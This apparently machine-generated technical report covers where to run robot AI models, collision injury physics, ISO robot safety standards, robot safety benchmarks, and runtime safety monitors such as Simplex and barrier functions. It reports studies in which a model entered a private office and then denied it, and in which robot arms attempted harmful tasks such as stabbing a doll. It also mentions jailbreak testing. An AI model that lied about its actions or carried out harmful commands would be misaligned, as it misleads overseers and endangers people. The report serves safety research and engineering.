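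Faster software has weakened the speed argument for using a server. According to 智东西's *上海AI独角兽，开源具身端侧推理引擎，延迟降至26ms* (2026) ("Shanghai AI unicorn open-sources an on-device inference engine for embodied AI, cutting latency to 26 ms"), a program called APXInf reduced the latency of an 8-bit π0.5 on Thor from 278 ms to less than 26 ms. The figure is plausible, since the roofline rule gives a minimum of about 20 ms for a model of this size with 8-bit parameters. It is also less than half the A100's time in the tape experiment, even excluding network delay. Similar optimization would speed up the server too, but further speed helps little once the robot meets its deadline. The ROSA paper makes this point in arguing for sharing GPUs.

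The arguments for computing off the machine based on battery life, price and model size still apply even with better software. They come mostly from companies that rent out or sell servers, although Nvidia also sells onboard modules.

How much each argument counts depends on the machine:

| Machine | Best place for the large model | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed factory arms | Shared server nearby | Wired network, many robots to share the cost, and most can pause safely |
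| Warehouse robots on wheels | Shared server nearby, with local navigation | Long shifts on one battery, a network the operator controls |
| Home robots | Onboard for movement, cloud for planning | Unreliable Wi-Fi, private images, no fleet to share a server |
| Cars | Onboard | Gaps in coverage, and enough power for a large computer |
| Drones | Onboard, with a small model | A lost connection in flight, no room for a heavy module |

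The case for offloading is strongest for the factory arms. If their server fails, they can stop and hold still, which loses production time but rarely hurts anyone. The case is weakest for cars. At 50 km/h, a car travels 139 meters during a ten-second gap in coverage, and its onboard computer barely shortens its range. For drones, there are strong reasons for and against offloading. They would gain the most flight time from leaving the computer on the ground, but they can't stop and wait in mid-air, so they need enough computing power onboard to hover, avoid obstacles and land.

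### What has to stay on the machine

Every machine's joint controllers have to stay onboard. They typically run up to 1,000 times a second, and a round trip over Wi-Fi 7 takes about 5 ms, or five control cycles at the top rate, even before any computing. Balance control in a walking robot and control of any movement that has to stop on contact must stay onboard for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues want to move nearly everything else to the server, but they also leave low-level control and emergency stopping on the robot.

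The robot also needs to detect when answers stop arriving and to have a safe response that it can carry out alone. For the kitchen robot, the microcontroller that brakes when the current image is 0.40 seconds old can do both. A car needs enough local driving ability to pull over. A remote model can add another check. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. But the command to halt reaches the humanoid only while the connection works, so the robot still needs a local system that can stop it.

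## How moving machines injure people and what limits apply

If the kitchen robot fails to stop in time, the harm depends on its speed and weight and on whether the person can move away. In a free impact the person can. Engineers model it as two masses colliding through a spring, which stands for the skin and muscle that give way:

μ = 1/(1/m(person) + 1/m(machine))
energy = μv²/2

Here v is the closing speed, and μ is the effective mass of the collision. When the 25 kg robot hits a standing 75 kg person at 1 m/s, μ is 18.75 kg and the body absorbs up to 9.4 joules. Doubling the robot's mass would increase that energy by 60%, and doubling its speed would quadruple it.

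When a vehicle hits a pedestrian, the severity of the injury depends almost entirely on speed, as the table shows. The vehicle's weight hardly matters. A 1,800 kg car and a 75 kg pedestrian have an effective mass of 72 kg, and a van twice as heavy as the car raises it by only 2%.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| Kitchen robot hits a standing person at 1 m/s | 9 J |
| A 1 kg pan falls 1 m onto a foot | 10 J |
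| A 70 kg humanoid, 1.7 m tall, topples over | 580 J |
| Car hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h | 2,500 J |
| Car hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h | 6,900 J |

The severity of an injury depends on clamping, contact area and temperature as well as energy. A person caught between a machine and a wall can't move away, and the motor keeps pushing after the first contact, so even a slow machine can crush a hand. Contact area matters because pressure is force divided by area. A person can bear a force of 140 newtons from a flat, palm-sized surface but not from the corner of a metal bracket. A hot load can injure someone without any force. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, water at 60 °C causes third-degree burns in about six seconds.

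### Limiting the force of contact

The main safety standards for robots come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In February 2025, it published a new edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* describes it as a thorough revision of the 2011 version. The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work close to people, according to *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*. It also drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application. For example, the same arm can be harmless when it holds a sponge and dangerous when it holds a bread knife. These rules apply to industrial workplaces, so this report uses them only as a point of comparison for the kitchen robot.

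One of the two main methods, power and force limiting, allows contact but caps its force. The body part compresses like a spring of stiffness k until it has absorbed the energy of the collision. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/(2k), so

F²/(2k) = μv²/2
v = F/√(μk)

With F as the highest permitted force, v is the highest permitted speed.

When a robot's arm touches someone's hand, ISO/TS 15066 permits a force of up to 280 newtons for a brief bump and 140 for sustained contact. It gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per meter. Under the standard, the arm's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load, or 2.5 kg if the moving parts weigh 4 kg and the load is a 0.5 kg cup.

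μ = 1/(1/0.6 + 1/2.5) = 0.48 kg
v = 280/√(0.48 × 75,000) ≈ 1.5 m/s

The arm may therefore move quite fast where a hand is free to recoil. A hand against a counter can't recoil, so the formula must use the full 2.5 kg and the lower limit of 140 newtons. It then gives a maximum speed of 0.32 m/s, if the motor stops pushing at once. If the motor keeps pushing, even a gripper moving at only 5 cm/s exceeds 140 newtons 37 ms after contact.

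The robot's base is a bigger problem than its arm. For the lower leg, the specification gives a mass of 75 kg, a stiffness of 60,000 newtons per meter and a limit of 260 newtons for brief contact. If the robot's full 25 kg contributes to the impact, the permitted speed is 0.25 m/s. At 1 m/s the peak force would be about 1,060 newtons, four times the limit. Padding lowers the force because the soft layer and the leg act as two springs in series. Foam with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per meter would reduce the combined stiffness to 15,000 and double the permitted speed to 0.49 m/s, as long as the foam doesn't compress completely.

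The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 are set at the level where pain begins, which leaves healthy adults a margin before injury. But the limits come from tests on 100 adult volunteers, so they offer little guidance for toddlers or frail 90-year-olds. The specification also gives no higher allowance for brief blows to the face, skull or forehead. ISO still has a working group on biomechanical data for contact between people and robots.

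### Keeping a distance

The alternative, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before anyone can touch it. The stopping distance calculated earlier assumed an obstacle that stays put, but a person may walk toward the robot while it brakes. The protective distance is therefore

S = v(person) × (T + t(brake)) + v × T + v²/(2a) + C + Z

T is the response time and t(brake) is the robot's braking time. C allows for a hand or foot that reaches past the point where the sensor detects the person, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system can't measure the person's speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 m/s.

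For the kitchen robot at 1 m/s, with a dedicated distance sensor that triggers the brakes after 0.1 seconds, and with assumed values for C and Z, the sum looks like this:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks toward the robot | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) | 0.96 m |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot brakes | 1²/(2 × 2) | 0.25 m |
| Reach past the point of detection (C) | assumed | 0.10 m |
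| Position errors (Z) | assumed | 0.12 m |
| Total | | 1.53 m |

The robot accounts for only 0.35 m of this. The value of C assumes a sensor that tracks hands as well as legs. A cheaper sensor that scans only a horizontal plane at shin height can't detect an outstretched arm, so a companion standard, ISO 13855, allows 0.85 m for it. The protective distance would then be 2.28 m, more than many kitchens have between the counter and the opposite wall.

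### What the limits cost in work

When the robot moves at 1 m/s, every extra 100 ms of response time adds 26 cm to the protective distance, because the person covers 16 cm in that time and the robot covers 10 cm. If that space isn't available, the robot has to slow down. The next table shows both effects for three versions of π0.5 on Thor, using the response times worked out earlier. It doesn't imply that a VLA could serve as the protective sensor.

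| What triggers the brakes | Response time | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Top speed with a person 2 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated sensor | 0.10 s | 1.53 m | 1.32 m/s |
| π0.5, optimized | 0.155 s | 1.67 m | 1.22 m/s |
| π0.5, compiled | 0.38 s | 2.26 m | 0.84 m/s |
| π0.5, published software | 0.876 s | 3.55 m | 0.22 m/s |

Suppose the robot carries a cup 10 m, and a person is about 2 m away for 4 m of the route. At a steady 1 m/s, the trip would take 10 seconds. It takes just under 11 seconds with the compiled model and 24 with the published software. Sensing errors also slow the robot. If the uncertainty in the person's position grew by half a meter, the robot's top speed at 2 m with the compiled model would drop from 0.84 to 0.51 m/s.

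Builders can combine the two methods. A robot may run at full speed in an empty room, slow down as someone approaches, and continue within arm's reach only at a speed where a collision would stay below the force limits. For the unpadded kitchen robot, that speed is 0.25 m/s, a quarter of its normal speed. In a busy kitchen, it would move at that speed for much of the day and so carry fewer cups. A factory can avoid the slowdown with a fence, but the fence takes up floor space and prevents people from working alongside the robot.

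### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Both methods assume that a stopped machine is safe, and cutting the power reliably stops most robots. Many industrial arms have brakes that springs clamp shut as soon as the power fails, and a wheeled robot with such brakes stays where it is. A humanoid, however, stands only because its motors keep correcting its posture, so it falls if an emergency stop cuts their power.

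The humanoid can be roughly modelled as a rigid pole 1.7 m tall. Starting from a lean of five degrees, it reaches the floor after about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. A real humanoid with limp joints would partly crumple, so its head would usually land more slowly and closer to its feet. But it could still hit someone up to its own height away in any direction, so a stop that may end in a fall adds up to 1.7 m to the protective distance.

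To avoid falling, a robot could crouch or sit down before the power goes off, but the emergency stop would then depend on the battery, the sensors and the balance software for another second or two, and one of those may have failed. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* asks how to design safety systems for machines that can lose stability. Novanta supplies robot parts and sits on the ISO working group that has to answer that question.

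Existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots in industrial settings. According to ISO's original proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial settings. Facilities already use balancing robots, according to the proposal.

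The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to Novanta, drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation, so the requirements could still change. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026) shows that a European version is under way in parallel and lists it under Regulation 2023/1230, the EU's law on machinery.

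The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, including some of today's remotely driven humanoids, and it doesn't cover dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A separate second part is planned on how to fit such robots into a particular workplace.

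### What injury records contain

Robots rarely kill people at work in the United States. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years of federal records. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. People doing maintenance often have to work inside the fence with the usual protection switched off, where neither a force limit nor a protective distance helps them.

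Nonfatal injuries show a similar pattern. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, searched the severe injury reports that US employers must file and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mostly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso from being trapped or crushed by the arm. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet from being hit by the vehicle.

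Both counts are almost certainly too low. The researchers could find an accident only if its description made clear that a robot was involved. Employers file a severe injury report only when a worker is hospitalized, loses an eye or has an amputation, and the federal system leaves out most workplaces in states with their own agencies, including California and Michigan. Neither dataset includes near misses or people hurt at home. The counts can't be turned into a risk per hour without the number of hours people spent near robots.

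In warehouses, most of the debate concerns injuries in which no robot touches anyone. At many Amazon sites, robots bring shelves to workers, who stand in one place and pick items at a faster pace. In 2020 the news organization Reveal analyzed internal Amazon records and reported that serious injuries were about 50% more frequent at warehouses with robots. Amazon disputed Reveal's interpretation. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran found about 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic sites but about 77% more non-severe ones. The two analyses used different data and methods, so the effect on serious injuries remains unclear. The increase in non-severe injuries is consistent with strain from faster, repetitive work, which limits on a robot's force would not prevent.

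No comparable count exists for humanoids. Both US studies end before companies began to ship them in large numbers, and both classify robots only as stationary or mobile. The available evidence is mostly videos and a few legal disputes. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure, sued the company. According to CNBC, his complaint alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls the allegations false. Even if they are true, they describe a danger without showing how often humanoids injure people. The lack of recorded injuries is also weak evidence of safety, since so few humanoids have worked close to the public.

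### Gentle movements with harmful results

A robot can also hurt someone without exceeding any limit on force or distance. Rachman and colleagues imagine someone asking a care robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". Turning a tap takes little force, but water at 49 °C can cause third-degree burns in five minutes, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and an elderly resident may be unable to climb out. A thermometer and a fixed temperature cap would prevent these burns. But nobody can write a rule for every hazard in a home, such as a knife within a toddler's reach or a towel left on a stove, so the model has to recognize some of them itself.

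Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this ability. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) presents the first version. It draws on reports from about 100 US emergency departments, which record roughly 500,000 injuries a year. A language model turned these reports into situations with safe and unsafe actions, then made the questions harder by adding a detail that reverses the right answer. For example, handing someone a glass of water is normally fine, but not if the person is lying unconscious. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) extended the tests to images and video in ASIMOV-2.0.

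Scores on Google's safety tests rose quickly in 2026. The figures below compare the planning model ER 2 with its predecessor from April and two general models of the time. They come from Google's launch material, as reported in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026).

| Test | ER 1.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | ER 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows safety instructions | 47.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| Detects people within 1 m | 51.1% | 83.4% | 77.1% | 93.0% |

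The general models beat the older robotics model on both tests, so training for robots had not by itself made a model more careful. ER 2 still got 7% of the proximity cases wrong, and such errors matter in a kitchen. At 1 m/s the kitchen robot needs 1.53 m between itself and a person, so it would have to notice someone well before they came within a meter.

Two newer ASIMOV tests measure other abilities. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced in July, measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands to a VLA, predicts that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google's launch post gives no scores for it. The latest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out on November 10 and measures resistance to prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a score of 99.5%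 for Gemini 4 Argon. A high score shows that the model resists deliberate misuse, but it is little evidence of safety in the bath, where nobody intends any harm.

Several models from earlier in 2026 often fail to ask for help when they should. PurSec Lab's *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* contains 6,069 cases in which a robot should decline or ask a question first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26.4% of them, Gemini ER 1.6 in 16.5% and GPT-5.4 in 12.9%. The models did especially badly when an instruction could refer to more than one object. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in none of 420 such cases. If someone tells the kitchen robot to bring "the bottle" and both juice and drain cleaner are on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean rather than guess.

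### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

Good answers in text don't guarantee safe behavior in a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written questions and then as tasks for a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always chose the safe action. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another scenario, Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected it had been there. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a real home. But the gap between the two formats is a serious problem for any benchmark that consists of questions, including much of ASIMOV.

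A model can also recognize a danger but fail to plan for it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an agent that discussed obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans.

A builder who measures only task completion will miss a large share of such failures. The same paper cites SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recorded simulations against explicit safety rules. Policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18 to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one rule. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 completed the most tasks of the models tested as planners, but 41% of its runs were both successful and unsafe. These percentages depend heavily on how strict the rules are, since a light bump against a cupboard and a knife swung past a face may each count as one violation.

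Refusing to act is often the wrong response to a household hazard. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that many tests and safeguards look for dangerous instructions and block them. In a home, the instruction may be harmless and the danger may arise while the robot carries it out. If a kitchen robot is heating soup and someone leaves a towel beside the burner, stopping leaves the burner on. The robot has to move the towel or turn off the heat, and then finish the soup.

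Models do not reliably refuse even openly dangerous orders. In September, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the VLA MolmoAct2 controlled a pair of real robot arms. The five tasks included stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Of these, 20 came from one model on one task, so a builder couldn't count on refusals in any other task. Downing's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (2026) reports a higher share of attempts than those refusals would suggest, so the two figures probably count different things.

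In the model card for ER 2, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Read strictly, that rules out using these models in a robot that carries hot coffee through a shared kitchen, unless something other than the model keeps people safe.

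## Safety systems that check a learned model's actions

Nobody can test a VLA on every input it might receive. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows more than 10^362,000 different images. A mathematical proof could in principle cover all of them, but someone would first have to define exactly which images show a person. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts remains out of reach. Builders therefore put a safety layer between the VLA and the motors that is simple enough to analyze and can limit, replace or stop the VLA's actions.

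### A policy, a monitor and a backup

The standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture, combines a capable but unproven controller (here the policy), a monitor, and a simple backup controller that engineers trust. It dates from the 1990s, and engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. They now call the general approach runtime assurance, because the checks take place while the machine is running.

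Suppose the kitchen robot must stop at least 0.5 m from anyone standing in its path. Every 0.1 seconds, it goes through these steps:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as driving on at 1 m/s.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be after that action and checks whether it could still stop in time.
3. If it could, the motors carry out the action. If not, the backup controller brakes.

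The robot covers 0.10 m during the action, another 0.10 m if the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, and 0.25 m while braking. With the 0.5 m margin, the monitor accepts the action if the person is at least 0.95 m away.

The monitor needs no information about why the policy chose an action, so engineers can certify the monitor and the backup in advance and leave the policy unproven, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach that doesn't require a proven backup. The machine keeps calculating an escape path as it moves and can switch to the last safe one at any time.

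Engineers have to design the switching rule for each machine. It must take control from the policy early enough to keep the robot from hitting someone, but not so early that the robot gets little done. Engineers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), it never does in the traditional design, so the policy would permanently lose control of the kitchen robot the first time someone stepped in front of it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues' version returns control once it is safe and retrains the neural network while the machine operates. They tested it on a ground rover among obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

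### A barrier that slows the robot

A control barrier function changes the policy's command gradually instead of switching to a backup. It is a number h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. For the kitchen robot, with D as the distance to the person in meters,

h = D − 0.5

The safety layer allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining distance. If the robot approaches at speed v and the person walks toward it at speed w, h changes at a rate of −(v + w). The condition then becomes a speed limit:

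v ≤ α × (D − 0.5) − w

The robot drives at the policy's speed or at this limit, whichever is lower. The table uses α = 1 per second and a policy that always outputs a speed of 1 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Speed if the person stands still | Speed if the person approaches at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 0 |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | Back away at 0.5 m/s |
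| 0.5 m | 0 | Back away at 1 m/s |

When a person is standing still, the safety layer changes the command only if the person is less than 1.5 m away. At 1 m the speed limit is 0.5 m/s, so a policy command of 0.3 m/s passes unchanged.

The rule lets h shrink only in proportion to its size, so h shrinks more slowly as it nears zero and never falls below it. This holds only if the measured distance is right and the robot can do what the rule requires. If the person is standing still, the robot has to brake at no more than 1 m/s². If the person approaches at 1 m/s, the robot needs 2 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. For someone approaching at 1.6 m/s, the builder would have to lower α to about 0.77, and the robot would start slowing down earlier. The margin also has to cover how far the robot and the person move during the robot's response time.

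In three dimensions, a small optimization program finds the allowed command closest to the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes moving a gripper toward a jug at 0.2 m/s and sideways at 0.1 m/s, but the limit toward the jug is 0.05 m/s. The program lowers the speed toward the jug to 0.05 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper slides past the jug. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) says barrier functions are fast to compute and change a robot's behavior as little as possible.

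### Watchdogs, separate processors and failure rates

A monitor that shares a computer with the policy can freeze along with it. Builders therefore often run the monitor on a separate safety processor with its own power supply, clock and memory. A watchdog timer on that processor counts down and restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the processor stops the robot. Each command should carry a sequence number and the capture time of the image it was based on. Otherwise another program could keep resending a crashed policy's last command, which would restart the timer and hide the crash.

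An emergency-stop button works without the policy's software. Pressing it typically opens two separate circuits, either of which can cut power to the motors. A relay compares the two and blocks a restart if one is stuck. Sensors can also come in pairs, preferably of different kinds, such as a camera and a laser scanner, because steam or darkness may blind one but not the other.

The standard ISO 13849 grades such safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when someone needs it, even if nobody gets hurt. Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* lists the failure rates below from the 2006 edition of the standard, which ISO revised in 2023.

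| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure in nonstop use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1–11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11–38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38–114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114–1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140–11,400 years |

These rates matter more for a fleet than for one machine. If 10,000 kitchen robots each work 2,400 hours a year, a level d function will fail dangerously about 2 to 24 times a year across the fleet.

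To find the level a machine needs, a builder uses the standard's risk chart (reproduced by the compliance website Certifico) to rate how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can avoid the harm. For the kitchen robot, a serious injury is possible, people are often nearby, and most of them can step aside, so the required level is d. In a care home where residents can't step aside, the required level is e. Texas Instruments (2022) puts typical industrial machinery at level d and in some cases e.

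Reaching these levels usually requires two channels, or complete paths from sensor to motor switch. A channel that fails dangerously once in 30 years has a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only level b. If the robot has two such channels and a daily test that finds any failed one, both would have to fail on the same day. This would happen at a rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour if the failures were independent. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for instance through a shared power supply, the rate is over 200 times higher, which is why separate wiring and different sensor types matter so much. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains example circuits for every level.

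### What safety layers did for VLAs

AEGIS was the first safety layer to use barrier functions with a VLA. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it with π0.5 in *VLSA*. A vision-language model first names the object most likely to get in the arm's way. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position and size. The program then draws an ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper, and a barrier function keeps the two apart. The barrier calculation took 0.36 ms per step, about 1/47 of the VLA's inference time.

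Two later designs cover more of the arm. The system in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) also protects the wrist and forearm, and tracks a moving object. The system in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) maps all the occupied space around the robot and protects the whole arm and anything it is holding.

All three teams used SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tabletop tasks with an extra object near the target or in the arm's path. Agarwal also made the extra object move. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a real arm, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer. In the table, task success includes runs in which the arm hit something.

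| Test with π0.5 | Runs without a collision, before → after | Task success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal, simulation with moving objects | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 5 of 16 → 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 → 11 of 16 |
| Huang and colleagues, sponge | 0% → 100% | 30% → 5% |
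| Huang and colleagues, drawer | 0% → 100% | 45% → 5% |

The reduction in collisions is well supported. When Agarwal and Wilkinson's team ran AEGIS themselves, it avoided collisions in 69% and 73% of episodes, close to Hu and colleagues' result. The usual SafeLIBERO criterion is strict, counting any shift of the object by more than 1 mm as a collision. The remaining collisions are often milder. In Agarwal's tests with stationary objects, the median shift fell from 148 to 33 mm.

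The effect on task success varies much more. In simulation, avoiding collisions helps because a collision can ruin the task, for example when the fallen obstacle hides the target. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the demonstrations showed only direct paths, so the safety layer pushed the arm into positions that π0.5 had not learned to continue from. Another VLA, GR00T N1.5, did better with the safety layer. Its success rate rose from 35% to 40% in the sponge task but fell from 70% to 40% in the drawer task.

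Huang and colleagues then trained the models on demonstrations that reached the goal along several different paths, using the same number of recordings. After this training, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of the sponge runs and 75% of the drawer runs with the safety layer on. Demonstrations that steered around obstacles raised these rates to 75% and 90%. The original failures therefore came more from narrow training data than from the safety layer.

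A safety system can reduce collisions without helping the robot complete more tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues' method had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but both completed the task without a collision in just over half of episodes. On tasks that vary the object to pick up, their method reduced the success rate from 49.5% to 39.0%. The VLA sometimes kept trying to grasp an object that the safety layer would not let it touch.

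Wilkinson and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes when it also protected the object the arm was holding, compared with 76.7% when it didn't. They also ran the method on a real arm that put a banana into a bowl while a person and a ball got in its way. The arm completed the task twice in one continuous trial without a collision. This shows that the method can run in real time, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

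Huang and colleagues' safety layer prevented every collision in 240 runs with familiar obstacles, counting both VLAs and all training methods. But even if the runs were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as 1.2%.

### Halos for Robotics

Nvidia packages many of these parts in Halos for Robotics, which it launched on June 22, 2026. The first user is the humanoid robot maker Agility, according to *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026). The description that follows is based on Nvidia's product claims in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics*.

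Halos runs on IGX Thor, an industrial computing module with a built-in safety processor. NVIDIA says this processor has its own power, clocks and connections and is "SIL 3 capable". SIL is the scale of another functional-safety standard, and SIL 3 covers the same failure rates as performance level e. "Capable" means a builder can use the part in a system of that level, but a robot containing it doesn't necessarily reach that level. The software can keep AI programs, which run under Linux, separate from safety programs, which run under the real-time operating system QNX.

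One part of Halos uses cameras on the walls of a building to extend what a robot can detect. It works in four stages:

1. A learned model finds people and vehicles in the camera images and tracks them.
2. A second program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
3. A third combines the reports from different cameras and discards those that arrive too late.
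4. A program with a fixed set of states, running on the safety processor, stops the robot, changes its speed or switches its onboard safety functions off and on.

Nvidia's example is a forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the wall cameras detect nobody in the loading area, Halos switches off the onboard safety functions. It turns them back on when a worker enters or the images become unreliable. Nvidia says that safety and productivity are then "no longer in tension", but gives no figures for loading times or how often the cameras miss a worker. Nvidia also says that the certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

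On the forklift, a learned model's report can switch off a conventional safety function. This reverses the usual arrangement, as in Simplex, where a simple, proven system can overrule a learned one. If a stack of boxes hides a worker from the cameras, the images may look normal, and the forklift's own protection stays off because the fixed program on the safety processor, though working as designed, has wrong information.

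Nvidia and Agility argue that the older approach to safety doesn't suit humanoids. Traditional factory robots shut down when someone comes too close, which stalls their work, according to eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*. In *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证* ("Nvidia releases Halos software to speed up safety certification for commercial humanoids"), 杨 reports that Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says robots too weak to hurt anyone would also be too weak for useful work.

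Nvidia also has a commercial reason to promote this approach. Halos runs on Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia operates a laboratory that inspects products built on Halos before an outside body certifies them. Liang (2026) describes the strategy in the title *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*.

### When the monitor relies on a learned model

A barrier function can't protect a person the sensors miss. Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle, but the proof assumes that AEGIS has picked the right object and that the ellipsoid encloses the whole object. They trace most of the remaining collisions to errors in picking or enclosing the object. In one of Agarwal's tests, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name in six of 624 episodes, and the safety layer protected a different object.

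Learned perception is also far less reliable than the rest of a safety function has to be. If the kitchen robot meets people ten times an hour and may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, it can miss at most one person in ten million. Google's ER 2 had a 7% error rate for people within 1 m. A moving robot has more than one chance to detect each person because it takes many images, but someone hidden behind a chair in one image is probably hidden in the next one too.

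One response is to add a different kind of perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of the same learned component can fail together, and favors pairing different algorithms or sensors. A laser scanner can stop the kitchen robot for anything within a set distance without having to recognize a person. But it would also stop the robot for a chair, and it can't tell the cup the arm should grasp from the jug it should avoid. Wilkinson and colleagues build their map from laser and depth measurements, but still use a learned detector to mark the objects the arm may touch.

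### Stalled tasks and unsafe stops

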